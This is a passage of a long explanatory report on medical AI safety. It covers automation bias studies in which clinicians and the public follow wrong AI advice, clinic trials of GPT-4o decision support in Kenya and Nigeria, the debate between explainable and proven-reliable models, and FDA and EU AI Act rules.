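Researchers cannot use reports of injuries to calculate how often AI injures patients, because the reports give neither the number of injuries that AI caused nor the number of times people used it. They include injuries that would have happened anyway and miss those that nobody connected with AI. They also leave out patients who went to hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice, so they cannot show whether AI does more harm than good.

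The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare. If ChatGPT Health injured one in a million of its 40 million daily users, it would injure 40 people a day, and doctors might link very few of those injuries to the chatbot. The bromide case reached a journal because bromide poisoning is now rare and the patient eventually explained what he had done. If an asthma patient follows a chatbot's advice to wait until morning and dies overnight, the death will be recorded only as asthma unless someone checks the patient's phone.

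## Whether doctors and patients catch the errors

An asthma patient who follows a chatbot's advice at home may have nobody to check it. With clinical tools, a doctor or nurse reads the output and makes the final decision. How much this safeguard protects patients depends on how often the doctor or nurse notices errors.

### What a check requires

Suppose a language model recommends co-amoxiclav for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. To stop the error, the doctor has to know that co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin and have time to look up the patient's allergies. The doctor also needs some prompt to check this answer more closely than the others that day, and has to be willing to overrule a program that is usually right.

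Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong and a proper check takes three minutes, finding each error takes the doctor two and a half hours on average. A long run of good answers also gives the doctor less reason to look closely or to disagree.

Deferring to a good model can improve a doctor's average accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only the model is right in 190 and only the doctor in 40. A doctor who always defers gets 950 cases right instead of 800, but catches none of the model's 50 errors. To get more than 950 right, the doctor has to recognise which disagreements are among those 40.

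Fluent AI text lacks the warning signs that doctors get from each other. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake can usually be spotted, for example from a missed examination or an uncertain voice, whereas AI may give a wrong answer confidently. Seventeen of the 22 participants raised this concern. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no study that directly tested whether fluent writing makes people more likely to accept errors.

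Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it affected medicine long before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

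### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten categories the system suggested were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

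| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the team did not measure how well the radiologists read without AI, so the gap between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions combines the help from the former with the harm from the latter. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 40. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did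 include a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below it.

A hospital also wouldn't buy a system that is wrong 30% of the time. This error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because frequent errors gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious.

In an eye-tracking study, radiologists' median sensitivity for breast cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at these cases less often and for less time. They may therefore have missed some cancers because they searched less, in which case skill at recognizing cancer would not have helped.

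### Explanations as a warning sign

A doctor who could see that a model had used irrelevant evidence might reject its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see explanations of the predictions.

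The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray, and those from the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

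| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped modestly, but they did not fully offset the loss. Most of it remained even though the heat maps showed a visible sign that something was wrong. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

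Written explanations may be more helpful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a single diagnosis.

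However, GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists who saw the list were right 95.8% of the time, and those who saw the reasoning were right 94.0% of the time.

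Reading the reasoning also did not appear to help radiologists reject bad advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. With the list, they gave GPT-4's first choice 80.0% of the time. The comparison is rough because the cases behind these figures differed between formats.

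### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

Training might make doctors more alert to AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

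Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the unaltered recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points.

The trial shows that ChatGPT's errors can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training. It does not show how much the training helped, because every doctor had taken it. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the doctors given flawed advice may have done as well as they would have alone.

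Warnings from outside the model may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases, using advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained planted errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability score with a traffic light, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a wide interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit could be smaller with natural errors, because other models can recognise planted mistakes relatively easily but sometimes make the same real mistakes themselves.

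Doctors also reject or overlook good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 US physicians to diagnose cases with or without access to a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians in the NOHARM study also left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions.

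### Members of the public

Patients usually know less medicine than doctors, so they have less to check an answer against. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The team randomised them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses from each group.

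When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. Participants with a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

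The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model mentioned any relevant condition, partly because participants gave incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they got.

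At least another 34 points were lost after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

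The models made mistakes too. Two people who described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words got opposite advice from a model, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would have reversed the advice.

Comparing the participants with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the participants, because doctors wrote the scenarios and the models received them in full. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem, and it shows no sign that these models helped. The participants were not ill, though, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or with more panic.

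The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. The results of *SymptomAI* suggest that they do, but do not show whether users then made better decisions. The 2026 tests of ChatGPT Health and its competitors do not show this either, because researchers wrote the messages and no member of the public had to interpret the replies.

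Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models, the models named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of the human participants.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to bad advice. Clinics also need to know whether ordinary advice, most of it good, improves care.

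*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care there. Penda gave about half of them AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o reads the notes as the clinician writes them. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

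Physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18, which implies that roughly a third of visits without it had a diagnostic error.

In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it, although Penda judged the red alerts generally good. The share of uncorrected alerts fell substantially after managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues.

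OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts fuller notes may improve the notes more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool's effect on patients' outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups had different numbers of patients at each clinic, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. This difference too could be due to chance, since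 the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

As in the earlier study, reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes higher with AI. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed only 195 of the alerts in full. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases, so in at least 521 of these they ignored some or all of the advice. Clinicians in these clinics thus rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

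Such a tool can catch individual errors. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without AI Consult she would have sent home a child whose diagnosis a specialist later confirmed. The trial suggests that such cases were not common enough to make a large difference within two weeks, but it was too small to measure rare harms or benefits.

### Better notes without better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about ratings based on notes. At two clinics in Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients, wrote care plans and revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

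The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of 660 patients, and in 95% of cases they reported that the model helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The model's assistance reduced the share of plans with missing medication by 2.5 percentage points, while unhelpful tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

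Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 selected patients from the written record. They found errors 15.8 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had met those patients found a reduction of only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The academic doctors may have judged long-term risks such as high blood pressure better, or the physicians may have known things about the patients that were not in the notes.

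The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The members of the public who picked from a chatbot's suggestions performed similarly.

### When assistance helps and when it harms

The results from Jabbour and colleagues show how much depends on the model's error rate. Without heat maps, clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. If a share $q$ of a hospital's predictions were as misleading as the biased model's, the gains and losses would cancel out when

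$$(1-q)\times 2.9 = q \times 11.3$$

which gives $q \approx 20\%$. Below that share, assistance would help on average, even though clinicians would still miss many of the errors. The estimates are uncertain, but they explain how trials with planted errors can find harm while the Kenyan studies found fewer errors. The planted-error trials made a quarter to a half of the advice misleading, while the Kenyan panel judged only 4% of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate.

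The benefit of AI advice also depends on how often clinicians err without it. The Kenyan clinical officers made many errors that GPT-4o could detect. A specialist who is already right 95% of the time would benefit less, but a bad suggestion could do just as much harm.

Clinicians may also catch more errors if they form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice, because they can then compare the two. AI Consult comments on decisions that the clinician has already written down, while the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion as they read the image. But the Nigerian health workers also wrote their own plans first and still chose poorly among the recommendations, so forming an opinion first is not enough for people who lack the knowledge to judge the advice. None of these experiments varied the timing alone.

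Doctors in ordinary practice do not always copy what they receive. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from 2026, tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A statistical test could not distinguish the notes of doctors who received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who did not. The comparison does not show what the doctors did when a report was wrong.

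### Loss of skill

Long use of AI could weaken the independent knowledge people need to check its output. Agweyu and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which reported a risk that doctors lose skill after exposure to AI. The study did not randomise the doctors, so changes in their patients or workload could also explain the result. This makes it weak evidence that AI caused a loss of skill, though it is still a reason to monitor doctors' skills.

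In the 2025 Kenyan study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. These clinicians may have learned to avoid the errors or to write notes that do not set off the alerts. Testing the same clinicians with the tool switched off would help distinguish the two explanations.

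## Whether medicine should require explanations or proof of reliability

Clinicians miss many of a tool's errors, so a health system needs a reason to trust the tool beyond clinicians' review. It could require an explanation of each answer, which might make bad answers easier to spot. Or it could require proof from tests that bad answers are rare. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which medicine should require, and US and EU rules include some requirements of each kind.

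### Four positions

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies mood. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew on this kind of ignorance to argue that accuracy supported by empirical evidence matters most in a medical AI system. *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper that disputes his conclusion, quotes his central claim that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine".

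The history of surgery somewhat supports this view. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it. They could explain this decision with the plausible theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this explanation was wrong and that less drastic operations worked as well.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff can be justified in believing its results without following the computation, as long as the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers and real data, checks that the results do not depend on arbitrary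 modelling choices, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can understand without a separate explanation. An explanation added afterwards is a second model that imitates the first, and it cannot be completely faithful, because then it could replace the original. If it matches the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user does not know which cases. It can also match every prediction while using different variables. Rudin's example is a program that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the program's predictions, even though the program never uses race.

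Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods of explaining a model's output afterwards are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients and may give false reassurance. Like Rudin, they distrust such explanations, but they would keep the opaque model and validate it rigorously inside and outside the hospital that developed it, without requiring it to be explainable. They therefore disagree with Rudin mainly about whether a readable model could do the same job.

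### Readable models for records, images and text

Rudin's case is strongest for tables of named facts, such as age, blood pressure and test results. Rudin reports that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on such data when it is properly prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%, and reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data. Similarly, Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model slightly outperformed logistic regression and exposed the dangerous asthma rule.

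Durán and Jongsma have a good argument against heat maps but a weak one against Rudin. A heat map comes from another program, so a doctor needs a reason to trust that program too. This worry is justified, because some maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled a network. However, a readable model needs no second program, because the doctor reads the calculation itself. Durán and Jongsma reply that building interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of using AI, but the pneumonia results suggest otherwise, at least for tabular records.

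There is less evidence for images. MedicalPatchNet was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, but it shows only where in the image the evidence lies. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies included any form of explainability. Most of those used heat maps, and designs that are readable from the start were largely unexplored. Studies with explanations had slightly better average scores for outlining tumours (0.916 against 0.891), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the comparison does not test Rudin's proposal.

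Rudin also claims that Zech and colleagues could not have overlooked their network's reliance on the type of X-ray machine if they had used an interpretable model, or even an explained one. That is too confident, because their network could recognise the hospital from most regions of the film. A good map might have drawn attention to the metal tokens, but a difference in contrast across the whole picture would be much harder to see.

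Free text is harder still, because a model that answers any question in prose has no short list of named inputs to plot. A developer could use a language model to extract facts from a patient's notes and pass them to a readable formula, but the extraction would remain opaque. If the language model recorded "no asthma" by mistake, the formula would clearly display the false fact without indicating that it was wrong.

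Rudin suggests two possible rules. One would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require developers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Under either rule, a hospital could still use a language model for tasks that no interpretable model can do. The weaker rule seems easy to justify for predictions from tabular records, because the comparison takes little work and could show that the opaque model is unnecessary.

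### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A drug is a fixed substance that researchers test at a stated dose for a stated condition. The retinal network described by Gulshan and colleagues resembles a drug quite closely, because its parameters do not change after training and it detects one disease in one kind of photograph.

Even so, a network's proven reliability is less likely than a drug's to carry over to another hospital. Lithium acts on the patient's body, so its effect does not depend on the make of the hospital's scanner. An image network responds to whatever is in the file, which is why the COVID-19 networks did so much worse on films from other sources. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge a similar problem with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. They note that its reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

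The comparison is weakest for chatbots. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) points out that generative systems accept open-ended requests, do many different tasks and may answer similar inputs differently. A trial of a chatbot that takes medical histories in an urgent care clinic provides little evidence about its advice on drug doses for kidney patients. Developers also update these models frequently, so the version that passed a trial may no longer be the one in use.

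A hospital can make the comparison more accurate by keeping the model's version and instructions unchanged and allowing its use only for the task that researchers tested. The hospital then goes without improvements, including error corrections, until someone tests the next version. It also depends on the developer to keep the old version available.

*“Just” accuracy?* argues that when AI helps allocate medical resources, procedural fairness demands explanations even if the AI is accurate. If two patients need the last intensive care bed and a model with a proven record ranks one of them higher, the other patient's family cannot challenge the ranking unless they know what it was based on. The model may have relied on an error in the patient's chart, or on something that should not count, such as a disability. The argument is much weaker for a program that reads a single patient's X-ray, because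 that patient mainly needs the reading to be right.

A reliable prediction does not determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a premature baby whom an algorithm flags as likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately for safety, while another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore call reliability necessary but not sufficient for action. Doctors have to explain the options and risks to the parents, but they can do that without explaining how the algorithm computed its prediction.

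### The number of cases that proof requires

Proof of reliability is expensive when the errors that matter are rare. Suppose a model makes a severe error in a share $p$ of cases. The chance that a test of $n$ independent cases contains no such error is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves possible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

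The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases tested without a severe error | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 300 | about 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

In the Boston clinic, for example, the supervising physicians did not have to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations. That result is compatible with physicians having to stop up to about 3% of conversations in the long run, or 600 a year at a clinic that has 20,000.

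Ruling out a severe error rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a severe error. If one occurs, it takes about 4,700 cases in total, with no others. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every severe error. If they notice only half, 3,000 cases with no severe error detected rule out only rates above about 1 in 500.

A guarantee for all patients together does not cover each group separately. If 5% of patients have a rare type of cancer, a random sample needs about 60,000 patients to include 3,000 of them. Model updates can also make evidence outdated before a clinic has collected enough of it. A clinic that tests 50 patients a day needs 60 working days to reach 3,000, and if the developer changes the model after 40 days, the first 2,000 cases are evidence about a model the clinic no longer uses.

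An explanation cannot replace these cases, because it does not establish how high the error rate could be, but it can show testers where to look. The experiment with ink on skin photographs needed only 130 lesions to expose a serious fault because the investigators already suspected the ink. Researchers found the asthma rule by reading the pneumonia model, without sending any patient home. A trial of sending patients home on the model's advice might also have exposed the rule, but only after patients with asthma had been harmed.

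Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation methods against critics while accepting that some of the concerns are valid. The evidence supports their case most clearly where developers use explanations to find faults and then confirm them by experiment. It gives much less support to showing a heat map to a doctor making a decision about one patient.

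### Checks before and after release

Each stage of testing can catch faults that the others miss. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a program that reads patients' records and warns of sepsis.

The developer first carries out external validation. This can reveal that the program depends on one hospital's habits, but it does not detect cues that mislead the program at every hospital, as chest drains can.

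The hospital then tests the program on records of its own past patients. This can show that the laboratory reports a result in different units, or that the program does worse on the hospital's older patients. But past records can make the program look better than it would in live use. A blood sample taken at 9:00 may have no result until 11:00. If the test lets the program use that result from 9:00, the program could appear to warn doctors two hours earlier than it could in practice.

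A silent trial catches that mistake. The program runs on current patients, but nobody treating them sees its warnings, and researchers later compare the warnings with what happened to the patients. They can also count how many alarms a nurse would have received per shift. Because the staff don't see the warnings, a silent trial cannot show whether they would act on a false alarm, ignore a true one or stop looking for sepsis themselves. It also does not suit a chatbot that interviews patients, because the patients' answers depend on the chatbot's questions.

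Only a trial in which staff use a model's output can measure its effect on care, and even a large trial may be inconclusive, as the randomised trial in Kenyan clinics was.

Monitoring after release can detect changes that earlier tests could not have covered, such as a new scanner, a new disease or a software update. A sudden change in the inputs may show up within days, but a rise in rare errors takes much longer to notice. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a month and the rate of severe errors doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The next month still has about a 40% chance of containing no more than one such error, even if someone recognises every one.

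Treatment can also hide whether a warning was correct. If doctors respond to a correct sepsis warning with antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record may make the warning look false. Retraining the program on such records could teach it that these patients were safe, which would repeat the asthma mistake.

### The US rule on independent review

The FDA regulates only some health AI as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions, which Faruq and Deoras set out in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines. It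 must support health professionals with recommendations. Finally, it must let them "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose, users and patients, and listing the information the software needs. They should also describe in plain language the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The output should show the clinician what is known about the particular patient and what is not, such as a missing test result.

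An explanation under this guidance is therefore mostly a description of the product and its evidence, and of the relevant facts about the patient. The agency says it helps to know how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient to criteria in a guideline, but it does not ask for a faithful account of a neural network's computation. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, the 2022 version expected labels to describe the algorithm's logic in detail, which could be difficult for machine learning, while the new version accepts a description of the "general approach".

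The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. A program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions can avoid device regulation if only one drug is appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A program that also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection remains a device. Software that analyses medical images also remains a device, however good its explanations are. Software that gives recommendations to patients does not qualify for the exclusion either.

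Urgent decisions fail the fourth condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for them. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

Under the US rule, software does not count as a device if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, so the FDA does not assess its reliability before sale. Letting an explanation replace the agency's scrutiny works only if clinicians actually review it and can recognise a bad recommendation when they do. The experiments with planted errors give reason to doubt both, even when the clinicians had plenty of time.

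The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI that does count as a device. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes how the agency's rules developed around devices that do not change. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that proposes to assess generative AI devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is not even draft guidance. It lists 26 questions, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

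A general-purpose chatbot is better compared to a doctor than to a drug. But exam results help employers judge doctors partly because a person who can answer the questions can usually also read an X-ray or take a patient's history. A text-only model outperformed radiologists on questions about X-rays it could not see, so models' benchmark results need far more clinical confirmation than doctors' exam results.

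The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That could bring useful tools to patients sooner, but the missing evidence would then have to come from using the tools on patients, and monitoring is poor at detecting the rare severe errors that small trials miss.

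### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk and requires both transparency and testing for them. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it unsafe. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. A separate article requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

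These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices in the 2028 group.

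Under Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act, an explanation is whatever information lets a trained user interpret the output and recognise when not to rely on it. For some systems, that may include tools for explaining individual outputs, but the Act does not require a readable model or prescribe a test of whether explanations match how the model works. Rudin raised the same problem with an earlier EU data protection law, which did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

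Article 86 gives patients a narrower right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The right covers listed stand-alone uses, including emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but not medical devices as such. It therefore gives patients the most protection in decisions about access to care, where the fairness argument for explanations is strongest.

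Medical devices already have to meet the EU's device regulations, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) reports that negotiators did not exempt them from the AI Act's parallel requirements. That may change before August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal to make the device regulations the primary framework for medical AI.
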